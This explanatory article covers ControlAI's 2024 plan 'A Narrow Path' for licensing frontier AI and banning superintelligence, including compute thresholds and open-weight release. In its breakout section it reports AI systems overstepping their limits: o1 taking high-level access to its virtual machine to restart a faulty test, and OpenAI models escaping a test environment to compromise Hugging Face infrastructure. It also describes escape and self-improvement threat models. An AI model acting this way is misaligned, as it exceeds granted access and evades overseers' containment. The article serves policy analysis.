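# A Narrow Path: ControlAI's 2024 plan to license and limit frontier AI models

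## The plan and its background in October 2024

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan for preventing the development of artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published it online in October 2024. The group asks governments to ban certain kinds of AI system, license others above set levels of computing power, and create international bodies to keep those limits in force for at least 20 years.

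Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, wrote the plan with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. Wood (2024) calls Miotti the lead author in *The Narrow Path*, a write-up of a webinar with him. Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) announced *A Narrow Path* on 7 October 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, misdate it to December 2024, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) misdates it to April.

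*A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti*, a London Futurists podcast episode, lists ControlAI's slogans at the time, taken from the group's website: control deepfakes, control scaling, and control foundation models (the general-purpose models on which other products run). The plan drops most of these causes and focuses on the threat of superintelligence. Miotti has kept that focus since, and he argues for a worldwide ban in the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*.

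### The question behind the plan

In the launch post, Miotti and colleagues ask how to respond if AI carries a risk of human extinction. The response would have to solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable, with countries acting together and none imposing its will on the rest.

The plan depends heavily on this assumption. Somebody who thinks extinction is close to impossible has no reason to accept any of the measures that follow, and somebody who puts the risk at one in a hundred might accept the analysis but still find the measures too burdensome. Miotti is much more pessimistic. In Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024), a podcast interview released on 25 October, he said that extinction is the default outcome if companies build superintelligence without safeguards.

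A Narrow Path aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute interviewer that the number is "a forcing function". Policy proposals tend to stay vague, but drafters who commit to a figure have to go through their measures and ask whether, with all of them in place, they would really expect nobody to build superintelligence for that long. He likened this to working through a mathematical proof, although anyone can check a proof and this test depends on what the drafters themselves expect. A Narrow Path therefore lists measures meant to be jointly sufficient, while most policy papers offer measures that would help a bit. The choice of 20 years rests on a guess about how long governments need to build new institutions, agree among themselves and fund the missing science, with some slack because such projects overrun.

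A Narrow Path also estimates that superintelligence could arrive within three to 15 years. Miotti took the lower end from public statements such as those of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The upper end applies if making models bigger stops improving them but algorithms keep getting better. He put little weight on either figure, because even five or ten years is a tight deadline for a government.

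Miotti defined superintelligence loosely in the interview, at one point as AI smarter than any human and at another as AI smarter than most humans combined. These could be very different levels of ability, and no one has a way to measure when a system has reached either. Miotti concedes this, and the last of the plan's three phases is supposed to develop a way to measure it.

### Safety, Stability, Flourishing

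The plan has three phases. Phase 0, Safety, calls on each country to set up domestic laws and institutions at once, so that nobody develops superintelligence for 20 years. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who compared several proposals for halting dangerous AI work, describe the method as "defense in depth": licences tied to computing power, prohibitions on dangerous capabilities such as AI self-improvement, and a duty on developers to justify the safety of their systems, so that one layer catches what another misses. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions to stop the national measures from collapsing under rivalry between states, or because some state or private group goes ahead in secret. In Phase 2, Flourishing, with nobody developing superintelligence and the international system holding, scientists would lay the foundations for what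 the plan calls transformative AI, powerful enough to change the economy and the sciences but under human control.

At the webinar that Wood chaired, an audience member worried about following the phases strictly in order, because if governments left the concentration of power for later, one or two states or people might have entrenched themselves by then. Robert Whitfield of the One World Trust, a panellist, replied that he was not sure the plan forbids overlap, and that work on Phase 1 can certainly begin before Phase 0 is complete. He defended putting the pause first and long-term arrangements after it. His reading is reasonable, but he answered the worry about power mostly by restating which danger is more urgent.

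Much of the plan's reasoning depends on Phase 2, although it gets the least attention in debates about the plan. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti complained that AI has no measurement science. Developers do have scaling laws, which are observed regularities between a model's general performance and the computing power and data used to train it. With these they can forecast that a model ten times larger will be better, but not that it will write code at a particular human level, or at what size it will begin to persuade people. He compared the situation to the study of heat before thermometers, when a person could put one hand in cold water and the other in hot and write down the difference. An engineer designing a bridge can calculate the load that would make it collapse and stay well below it. If scientists could measure intelligence in the same way, governments could find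 the level at which a system becomes dangerous, set a limit some margin below it, and permit everything under that limit. Until then, in Miotti's view, they have to work with rougher limits.

ControlAI does not present the plan as a campaign against AI in general. Miotti expects upheaval during the 20 years even if every measure holds, with most human labour automated at current rates. But an AI that can do most human labour is not far from one that surpasses people across a general range of tasks. The plan therefore depends heavily on where regulators set the limit between the AI he wants to allow and the AI he wants to prohibit, and on the criteria they use to set it.

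### Weights, compute and licences

They would mostly use computing power, or compute. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A program sets these weights through training. It starts with random values, feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of repetitions, the weights contain what the model has learned.

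The amount of arithmetic in this process is easy to estimate. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP (a floating-point operation), and each token of text, a word or a piece of one, costs about six FLOP per weight: two for the guess and four for working out the correction. So

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights. Training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The speed of a chip or data centre is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A data centre with a theoretical speed of 10^20 FLOP/s would need a million seconds, or eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 FLOP at full speed. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of the theoretical speed, so the same computation would take about a month.

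A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, or a speed of hardware, above which a rule applies. Lawmakers like these thresholds because a developer knows the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. The thresholds cover frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time, and exempt small developers. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Miotti called it the best proxy available and also listed ways around it, including better algorithms and models such as OpenAI's o1, then a month old, which gain ability by doing more computation when they answer a question.

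After training, a model's weights are stored as a file. Some companies keep the file on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. These companies can watch for abuse, cut off users, fix faults or withdraw the model. Other companies release open-weight models, which means they publish the file so that anyone can download it and run the model on their own hardware. People often call these models open source, but Miotti objects to the term because the companies seldom publish everything needed to rebuild the model, and few people own the computers to do it.

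Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, because the developer can delete its own copy but not anyone else's. The safeguards are not secure either, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of the original training. A hospital might use it to adapt a model to its own records, but it can also be used to make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. Researchers have looked for models that resist this kind of change, but Barnett and colleagues rate the idea at the lowest of their three levels of technological readiness. They give the top rating to limits on the release of open models, which need no new technology. They write that preventing the use of dangerous weights becomes very hard once the weights are public, and that authorities might do better to prevent the training.

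Miotti uses the same fact to argue for controls on a few data centres now. He fears proliferation, the spread of a capable model or the means to build one to more and more actors, because governments would then have to either accept the danger or monitor everyone who might own a copy. He argues that early controls would intrude less on people's privacy. This holds only if the models are that dangerous, since otherwise there would be no need to recall them.

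Rules for developers are broadly of two kinds, reporting duties and licences, and the plan uses licences, the stricter kind. Under a reporting duty, a developer tells an authority what it is training or what its tests have found, and may carry on without needing approval. Under a licence, it may not begin or continue until the authority agrees, and the authority can refuse. A later ControlAI brief for lawmakers describes licences meant to ensure that models are safe before, during and after development.

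### The rules of autumn 2024

The European Union had the most developed law. Under its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, a general-purpose model was presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer had to notify the European Commission and could try to rebut the presumption. Unless it succeeded, it also had to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. These duties did not apply until August 2025. Llama 3.1, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was well above the threshold.

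President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including their safety test results and the measures they took to protect the weights. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 FLOP/s had to report those too. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, three and a half months after ControlAI published its plan. The closest current equivalent is an order of 2 June 2026. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it lets developers choose to give the government up to thirty days with a model before release.

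California had come close to enacting firmer rules. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut down the models they controlled, and submit to outside audits. It would also have allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, eight days before the plan appeared. He objected that a rule based on size and cost could give the public false assurance, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. That objection applies to compute thresholds in general, including those in ControlAI's proposal.

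States kept working on AI legislation after the veto. Newsom turned to a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), advises lawmakers to consider modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as harms that have already happened. This matters for a plan about extinction, because there can be no past case to cite. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, almost twice as many as the year before, and nearly 150 became law, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The subjects ranged from deepfakes to rogue AI.

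The federal government had taken a position on open weights that summer. On 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published a report on the subject. The NTIA examined marginal risk, meaning the danger that publishing a model's weights adds to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. It found too little evidence to justify restricting the models then available or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government leave publication unrestricted for the time being, gather evidence, and prepare to act if the evidence changed. It also saw benefits in openness for research and competition.

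In October 2024, neither European nor American rules required developers to get permission before training a large model, and official advice in Washington was to watch for evidence of danger without restricting the release of weights. ControlAI wanted to put the burden of proof on developers. Miotti said they should have to show what a system will and will not be able to do before they deploy it, as the builder of a nuclear plant must. Waiting for evidence made sense for the models the NTIA was examining, which had done little visible harm. But with a later model, the first good evidence of danger might come from copies already on other people's machines.

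## ControlAI's case for four bans

ControlAI would put that burden of proof on developers through four bans, which each country would adopt in Phase 0. The plan calls them safety conditions. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the later brief for lawmakers, defines each in a line or two:

- No superintelligent AIs: a system must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- No unbounded AIs: nobody should develop or deploy a system without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that the AI will not use certain dangerous capabilities.
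- No environmental breakout: a system must not be able to escape its designated environment, or to reach outside systems and networks to an extent that the regulator considers unsafe.
- No AIs improving AIs: AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems, particularly ones that people did not write directly.

A regulator could not easily enforce a ban on superintelligence alone, because the ban limits general intelligence, which nobody can yet measure. The other three bans let the regulator also check who did the research behind a new model, whether a system has stayed where its developers put it, and whether they can explain in advance what it will do.

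### AIs improving AIs

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how the process repeats. One AI creates a second, which creates a third, and each is better at AI research because it is better at intellectual work than the last. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. Forethought uses the term broadly, for everything from projects where people still do almost all the work to projects where AI does all of it. It also includes both AIs that edit their own files and AIs that build entirely new systems.

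Miotti takes a similarly broad view in the Future of Life Institute interview. He calls the ban necessary for any safety regime, because a developer could otherwise use a permitted AI to produce one that breaks every limit the regulator has set. Much of his worry is about speed. People do not understand today's models well, and he does not believe they could follow what was happening if AIs were improving one another at machine speed.

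His clear example of what the ban should prevent is GPT-4 giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5. Companies would need protocols against this and would have to teach their staff that it is dangerous. He was less definite about an OpenAI researcher who uses code from a language model to improve the company's systems. He said that the danger grows as people delegate more of the work, and that courts would have to settle the edge cases. He also said that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers, so the ban would have affected existing practice from the start.

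Some uses would stay legal. For example, Nvidia could still use AI to design chips, and a company could have an AI transcribe a meeting about AI development. In a reply under the launch post, Miotti and colleagues said the ban applies only to "found systems", their term for AI produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by humans.

### Breaking out

Developers normally run a new model inside a restricted environment, such as a virtual machine with no internet connection. If the model can get out, the restrictions no longer contain it. Miotti compares such a model to a prisoner who can open the cell door.

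Miotti cited an example from the month before the plan appeared. OpenAI had given its o1 model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a computer to find a hidden piece of text. The exercise was faulty and could not be solved as intended. According to Miotti, o1 gained high-level access to the virtual machine around it, started a fresh copy of the exercise and solved that one. The model crossed one boundary but never left the server, and he acknowledged that people disagree about whether this counts as breaking out. He wants outside inspectors, not the companies, to decide such questions.

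A later case is harder to dispute. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes the incident and notes that OpenAI reported it publicly and to the European Union's AI Office.

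The interviewer asked Miotti whether companies would prevent breakouts anyway out of self-interest, since a hedge fund, for example, does not want its trading model to break the law. Miotti replied that everybody also has an incentive not to go extinct, yet companies continue to build systems that they call an extinction risk. In the short term, they can gain by giving an AI more access. He therefore wants compulsory rules, and he sees a strong case for legal liability too, so that developers pay when they fail to prevent harm. The OpenAI episode supports him, because the company had every reason to keep its models inside its own test and they still got out.

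Under the ban, a developer that discovers that a model can break out of its environment would have to remove the ability or constrain it. If the developer can do neither, Miotti says, the model should not exist. But whether a model can break out depends on the environment. A model that escapes from a badly configured virtual machine may be unable to escape from a better one, so a test result applies only to the environments tested.

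The brief extends the ban to access that the developer or user has authorized, if the regulator judges it unsafe. This could matter more in practice than escapes do. People have begun to connect AI agents to their email, calendars and payment accounts, and the interviewer wondered whether a model with such access might buy itself more computing power without needing to escape. Under the ban, a developer might have to withdraw features that its customers want.

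### Why developers cannot predict what a model will do

Miotti admits that "unbounded AI" is an arcane name. An AI is unbounded if its developer cannot reliably predict what it will and will not be able to do, and so cannot make a safety case for it.

In training, a language model picks up whatever abilities help it predict text, such as translation or writing code, whereas a programmer who writes a tax calculator decides line by line what it does. Miotti says developers grow these systems more than they design them. Developers then have to find out what a model can do. He says they may test it for a week, and people may still be discovering new capabilities a year later.

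Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but failing may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way. The same model may succeed with a different prompt, more computing time or a web browser. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, adds in *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* that some dangerous capabilities may only become apparent once a system is working in complex real situations. It calls testing before deployment necessary but not sufficient.

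An AI's skill at one task is also a poor guide to its skill at another. Mateusz, in *Bounded AI might be viable*, gives two examples from early 2025. OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but could not play tic-tac-toe optimally, even with instructions in its prompt. The company's Deep Research tool failed to add four-digit numbers, which an older OpenAI model did easily.

In 2024, companies trained their models to behave well mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Miotti compared this to training an animal you do not understand, with candy for good behaviour and a stick for bad. You see how it behaves during training, but you learn little about what is going on inside it or how it would act elsewhere. When his interviewer said that ChatGPT seemed helpful and aligned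 with his own values, Miotti replied that he was happy with its answers too, but that companies are building autonomous agents, and people can't infer much about those from good behaviour in a chat window.

### What a safety case would have to show

Engineers in other dangerous fields answer this kind of question with a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence, cited in World Economic Forum (2025), defines this as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The environment matters because an AI that is safe on a hospital's closed network might not be safe on the open internet.

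*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), published in the same month as the plan, applies the idea to companies that build frontier models. It proposes that these companies should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it does not pose an unacceptable risk. A safety case is one way to do so. ControlAI goes further and would ban any system that lacks one.

Miotti starts from a list of capabilities of concern, which would include anything dangerous or anything illegal in the country in question. His examples are helping someone develop biological weapons and giving out classified information about nuclear weapons. For each item, the developer would have to show that its system will not do it. ControlAI would let the developer choose how to show this.

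An AI that looks for cancer in medical images would pass easily. Its developer can point out that it has only trained on pictures of cancer, takes in images and puts out text, and has no connection to anything that runs code. It is therefore very unlikely to hack another computer or improve itself. Miotti makes a similar argument for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins, which is much more powerful but can only produce protein structures. He concedes that nobody can be completely certain even here. His argument also covers only what the system does by itself. If biological weapons are on the list, AlphaFold's developer might also have to show that its predictions would not help somebody design a toxin.

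ChatGPT, as it was in October 2024, would almost certainly have failed. OpenAI had trained its model on an enormous range of text, and nobody could predict everything users would get it to do. It usually refused to help with weapons, but users kept finding ways around the refusals. Miotti says in the interview that nobody has yet managed to bound a general system. He does not name ChatGPT as a failure, but it is hard to see how it could be an exception.

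Taken literally, the ban would therefore have removed every general-purpose chatbot from the market, unless the regulator kept the list of capabilities very short or accepted weak arguments.

Miotti thinks general systems could pass one day. A developer might use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to show that a dangerous ability is absent. Or it might leave all chemistry out of the training data and show that the model has not learned it from elsewhere. The second option is difficult because chemistry turns up in news reports, novels and recipes. A user could also paste a chemistry textbook into the prompt, and a model that is good at reasoning might learn enough from it.

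The interview and the brief also set different tests. Miotti told the interviewer that a developer should be able to say what its system will and won't be able to do. In the brief, a safety case is an argument that the AI won't *use* the capabilities of concern. A model that contains the recipe for a nerve agent but reliably refuses to reveal it would fail the first test and pass the second. ControlAI needs to say which test it means, because AI companies devote much of their safety work to making models refuse reliably.

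The brief's ban also raises a timing problem, because it covers the development of unbounded AI as well as its deployment. A developer that doesn't know what a training run will produce can't write a safety case before the run. The choice of training data may be enough to support a safety case for a narrow system, but the rule would probably stop all training of general systems until the science improves, which may be what ControlAI intends.

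### Another definition of bounded AI

Mateusz, who wrote his post at the research group Convergence Analysis, defines unbounded AI almost as ControlAI does. He calls an AI unbounded if nobody can justify an upper limit on its capabilities that is low enough to rule out catastrophe. He too gives AlphaFold as an example of a bounded system. But he disagrees with ControlAI about what a developer must show.

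To decide whether a system is bounded, he asks how large its effects could be inside the domain it was built for, how large they could be outside it, and whether human operators could interrupt them in each case. The system is bounded if the answers are enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. People usually have less control over the outside world than over the domain, so he wants tighter limits on outside effects. Under his test, the less sure the developer is about a system's effects, the stronger the assurance it needs that operators can stop the system in time. ControlAI's definition has no such trade-off. Its brief requires shutdown procedures from developers that apply to train large models, but these do not replace the safety case.

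Mateusz applies the test to the whole arrangement, including the model, the software around it and any human checks. One of his examples is an AI laboratory assistant that reads the literature, looks for possible drugs and runs experiments on them. A trustworthy person or a program without AI would check each experiment before it goes ahead. The assistant would need to understand biochemistry but lack other skills, such as persuading people or copying itself to other computers. It might pass under his definition, but under ControlAI's the developer would also have to show that the assistant, which is designed to be good at biochemistry, will not help anybody make a biological weapon.

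Mateusz recognizes this difficulty. He calls a domain high-risk if the abilities that make an AI useful there are hard to separate from those that make it dangerous, and he thinks such domains are common. His examples include medical research, psychotherapy and self-driving cars. He would also allow an AI programmer as long as it cannot deliberately plant vulnerabilities in its code, but anyone who can write secure software knows a lot about writing insecure software. He leaves open whether any range of capabilities would let an AI deliver the main benefits of superintelligence without the catastrophic risk.

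The two proposals also have different purposes. Mateusz hopes that if bounded systems prove useful enough, companies will have less reason to race towards general ones, while ControlAI is not relying on companies to choose bounded systems.

### Why ControlAI wants all four

If a government adopted the other three bans but let AIs improve AIs, a company could start with a general model that is less capable than a human, stays in its environment and has a sound safety case. The company could ask the model to find better training methods and use them to build a successor, which would do the same faster. Superintelligence would still be illegal, but by the time the regulator had examined one generation, the company might be several generations further on, and the first model's safety case wouldn't cover any of the later ones.

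If the government left out the breakout ban instead, a model could copy itself to computers that the regulator does not know about. The regulator would have no operator to question and no way to shut the model down. The model could then acquire more computing power and start improving itself, and the regulator would be unable to enforce the other bans against it.

Without the ban on unbounded AI, the regulator would have to rely on tests to enforce everything else. If nobody has yet found the prompt that shows otherwise, a developer could report in good faith that its new model is less capable than a human and cannot escape. Miotti says that if developers do not know everything a system can do, they cannot rely on any of their other assumptions about it.

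It is harder to show that the plan needs the ban on superintelligence itself. A company's human researchers could train a much larger model without using AI to design it, keep it locked up, and present a safety case that covers biological weapons, nuclear secrets and hacking. If the regulator accepts the case, nothing prevents the model from surpassing people at science, strategy and everything else not on the regulator's list. But Miotti considers it very hard to predict the limits of a full superintelligence, so an honest regulator should reject the case. The ban on superintelligence is then mostly a backstop in case the regulator makes a mistake or its list is too short.

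So each ban closes a route that the others leave at least partly open. This does not prove that the four bans are sufficient together, which is what Miotti aimed for. Somebody could still ignore the law or move to a country that has not passed it.

### What developers could still build

Miotti wants to keep AI as a tool, like the cancer scanner and AlphaFold, and to prevent what he calls a successor species. The ban on superintelligence would allow AlphaFold, even though it already predicts protein structures far better than any human, because the ban concerns general tasks. Ordinary software is also exempt, so people could still write programs by hand and use them to optimize other handwritten code.

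When the interviewer described bounded AI as another name for narrow AI, Miotti disagreed. He believes a general system could also be legal if it stays below the human level and its developer can show where its limits are. Under ControlAI's bans, an AI that equals people but does not surpass them could be legal in principle, although its developer would find it very hard to write the safety case. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, is stricter and wants to prevent both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

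The interviewer also raised the objection that controlling what everybody on Earth may build is authoritarian. Miotti answered that nobody may build a nuclear bomb in their backyard or make biological weapons, and that most people are glad of this. He accepted that the bans involve trade-offs, including one between speed and safety. His comparison with weapons is a fair reply to anyone who thinks banning a technology is always tyrannical. But an AI that is about to surpass human intelligence is much harder for an inspector to recognize than a nuclear bomb.

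### Penalties

If a developer breaks one of the bans, ControlAI would let the regulator take away its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue it under criminal law. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments promised to identify thresholds of unacceptable risk. ControlAI presents the banned capabilities as those thresholds, which makes the bans look as if they fulfil that promise, although the governments had not agreed to these particular thresholds.

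The bans apply to every model, including those below the compute thresholds at which a developer needs a licence. This closes a loophole, since a small model could also escape or help to build a better one. But the regulator could not threaten to revoke the licence of a developer that never needed one, so it would have to rely on deletion and prosecution. Without a licence application, it might learn of the model only through a whistleblower or an accident. The brief does not specify who would check the safety case for a model that needs no licence.

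## Three licences and the publication of model weights

A national regulator would check a developer's plans before the developer begins training a model above the thresholds. ControlAI describes this regulator in its brief for lawmakers, which also has American and British versions. All three versions have the same licences and thresholds but differ on where in government the regulator would sit.

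### The regulator

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023. They study advanced models and advise their governments, but they can't forbid anything. ControlAI wants lawmakers to turn these institutes, and similar ones elsewhere, into independent regulators that license developers and enforce safety standards.

For the United States, ControlAI proposes an agency outside the Commerce Department. The President would nominate its commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial markets, has a similar structure. Congress could also put the agency in another department, but ControlAI advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would hinder their work with American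 companies. The Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but gave it no licensing power.

Fees from the companies could fund the American agency, as fees from drug makers help fund the Food and Drug Administration. ControlAI expects this to speed up decisions. Relying on fees would also give the agency a financial reason to want more applicants, even though it might have to refuse most of them.

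ControlAI's British version puts the regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The same department sponsors Ofcom, the communications regulator, which decides its own cases, so this placement may not make the AI regulator less independent than the American commission.

Each regulator would have a board that sets the thresholds, decides which capabilities matter for licensing, and can order the shutdown of a model or application. A scientific advisory group would keep the board informed about new capabilities and risks. The figures in the brief are therefore starting values, which the board could change without a new law. Under *A Narrow Path* itself, the regulator could also halt whole projects and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

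### Who applies, and with what evidence

| Licence | Who needs it | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training licence | A developer that wants to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP | Present a detailed plan for reducing the risks, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Compute licence | A cloud provider or data centre that operates above 10^17 FLOP/s | Track its hardware and check who its customers are |
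| Application licence | A developer that wants to build an application on a licensed model | Keep any changes to the model within the safety rules and, in the American version, declare the purpose and sector |

A developer's plan for a training licence would have to match the commitments that 16 companies, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies promised to define levels of risk that they would consider intolerable, to explain how they would keep their models below those levels, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. These promises were voluntary, but ControlAI would require developers to show how they will keep them before starting a large training run.

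A risk plan is easier to write than a safety case. The developer only has to say which tests it will run and how it will respond to dangerous results, and it can do this before the model exists. But ControlAI's ban on systems without a safety case applies to licensed models too, so a training licence alone would not make a model legal.

The compute licence applies to the owners of the hardware. Under know-your-customer checks, a practice taken from banking, a cloud provider would establish who its customers are before renting them large amounts of computing power. One Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, has a theoretical speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million to $21 million at two to three dollars an hour. A provider would certainly notice an order of that size. A customer who wanted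 to hide the run could split it among ten providers, and only someone who saw all ten sets of records could tell. The brief does not specify whether providers would have to send their records to the regulator.

Hardware tracking is more basic, because authorities have to know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down, as Barnett and colleagues point out. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti also hoped for chips that could check whether a training run is authorized and whether the operator's licence is still valid. Researchers were working on prototypes, but he did not want governments to wait for them, since inspectors can already visit data centres.

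The application licence would have by far the most applicants. OpenAI said in late 2023 that two million developers were building on its models. To handle this volume, ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications that do not significantly upgrade the model's capabilities. A company that uses a licensed model to tutor schoolchildren would probably get its licence at once, while one that trains the model further to plan laboratory experiments might face a full review. In the American version, ControlAI says applicants must declare a purpose because a company could otherwise build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use of it.

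ControlAI claims in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a cap on computing power would leave 99% of useful AI development unaffected. This is plausible for the training licence, because few developers train models above 10^25 FLOP. But if most businesses want to use those models, many developers would still need an application licence.

### Which facilities the thresholds cover

A data centre at the compute threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s has about 100 H100 chips. At full speed, it would reach the training threshold after

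10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^17 FLOP/s = 10^8 seconds,

or about 3.2 years. At 40% of full speed it would take almost eight years, by which time the model would be hopelessly out of date. A developer who wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 2,900 chips.

So the compute licence covers many facilities that could not realistically train a model large enough to need a training licence. A hundred H100s fit into 13 servers and cost a few million dollars, and universities and start-ups own clusters of this size. President Biden's reporting threshold for clusters was a thousand times higher, and only the largest clusters of 2024 could reach it. But his threshold for models was ten times higher than ControlAI's.

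A low compute threshold makes the licensing requirement harder to evade. If the threshold were 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, just above what a 100-day run requires, a developer could link two or three slightly smaller data centres and train without any of them having a licence. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the developer would have to link about 30, which would be slow and difficult because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data. However, the lower threshold also means the regulator has to license and inspect many operators who will never train a frontier model.

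As chips get faster, more hardware owners would need a compute licence. A single rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which came out after the plan, runs at about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is enough to require a licence.

The brief also does not define how to count FLOP/s. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers that most developers used for training in 2024. A cluster of 60 chips is below the threshold if the count uses 16-bit speed and above it if the count uses 8-bit speed. The board would have to choose a measure before anyone running such a cluster could tell whether they need a licence.

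### The plan's other limits

The two figures come from the brief. Miotti gave no numbers when he described the licensing regime to the Future of Life Institute in October 2024, but he described two further limits. One is a test of general intelligence. The regulator would give an AI the same tasks as people who work remotely, and an AI that did better than them would be treated as having crossed a compute threshold. The test is a fail-safe in case better algorithms produce a very capable model with little computing power. Miotti chose human performance as the standard because an AI at that level could do AI research.

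ControlAI keeps a small part of this idea in the brief, where it says the regulator would oversee companies above certain compute thresholds and "general intelligence benchmarks". It does not name the benchmarks or set a pass mark, and all three licences depend on computing power or on an existing licence.

The remote-worker test would be difficult to put into a licensing law. Remote workers include translators, bookkeepers and software engineers, and a model might beat the translators long before it can keep a company's books. Someone would have to decide which jobs count and how to combine the results. A developer also applies for a training licence before training, but the model can only be tested afterwards. A developer could legally train a model with 10^24 FLOP and then discover that it should have had a licence. If it has already published the weights, the regulator can do very little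 about it.

The other limit is a cap on the total computing power of any one data centre. Miotti called it "pretty high" and compared its purpose to that of breakout time in nuclear agreements, the time a country would need to build a bomb if it broke the rules. Inspectors who know a data centre's speed can calculate how long a forbidden training run would take there, as in the 3.2 years above. An operator who wanted to go faster would have to smuggle in more chips. The brief has no such cap, so an operator with a compute licence can apparently build a data centre of any size.

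ControlAI's founder had supported stricter limits a year earlier. *Taking control* (2023), which Miotti co-wrote, divides AI development into three zones. Developers of small models could carry on as before. Above a "danger threshold", developers would have to give a regulator affirmative evidence that the risks are acceptably low. Nobody could develop artificial general intelligence above a "moratorium threshold". The paper recommends starting the moratorium at 10^24 FLOP and revising the thresholds as algorithms improve. The brief requires developers to get permission above 10^25 FLOP and relies on ControlAI's four bans for its absolute limits.

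### What ControlAI says about open release

None of the three versions of the brief mentions open weights. ControlAI does not list publishing them among the prohibited activities and has no separate licence for it. Other proposals do include one. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), for example, describes an oversight system in which the government licenses the hardware for frontier AI, the creation of frontier systems and their dissemination. The first two roughly match ControlAI's compute and training licences. ControlAI's application licence covers what people build on a model rather than distribution of the model itself.

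Miotti gave a more direct answer when the Future of Life Institute interviewer asked whether the plan's goal of non-proliferation would limit open-sourcing. He said that sufficiently powerful AI systems cannot be allowed to spread ungoverned across a planet whose eight billion people include terrorists and sociopaths. He was not opposing all open release, because he applied this only to systems above a certain level of capability and danger, which he did not specify.

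His reasoning is that every additional holder of a dangerous technology adds to the risk. Suppose that a model makes a catastrophe possible, and that each person who has it independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. With n holders, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n.

This calculation assumes that anyone who has the model could use it to cause a catastrophe, and that each holder independently has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one holder causes a catastrophe is then about one in 100,000 for ten companies, and 63% for a million people who have downloaded the weights. Nobody could cause a catastrophe with Llama 3.1 just by wanting to, so the number of people who have it matters much less.

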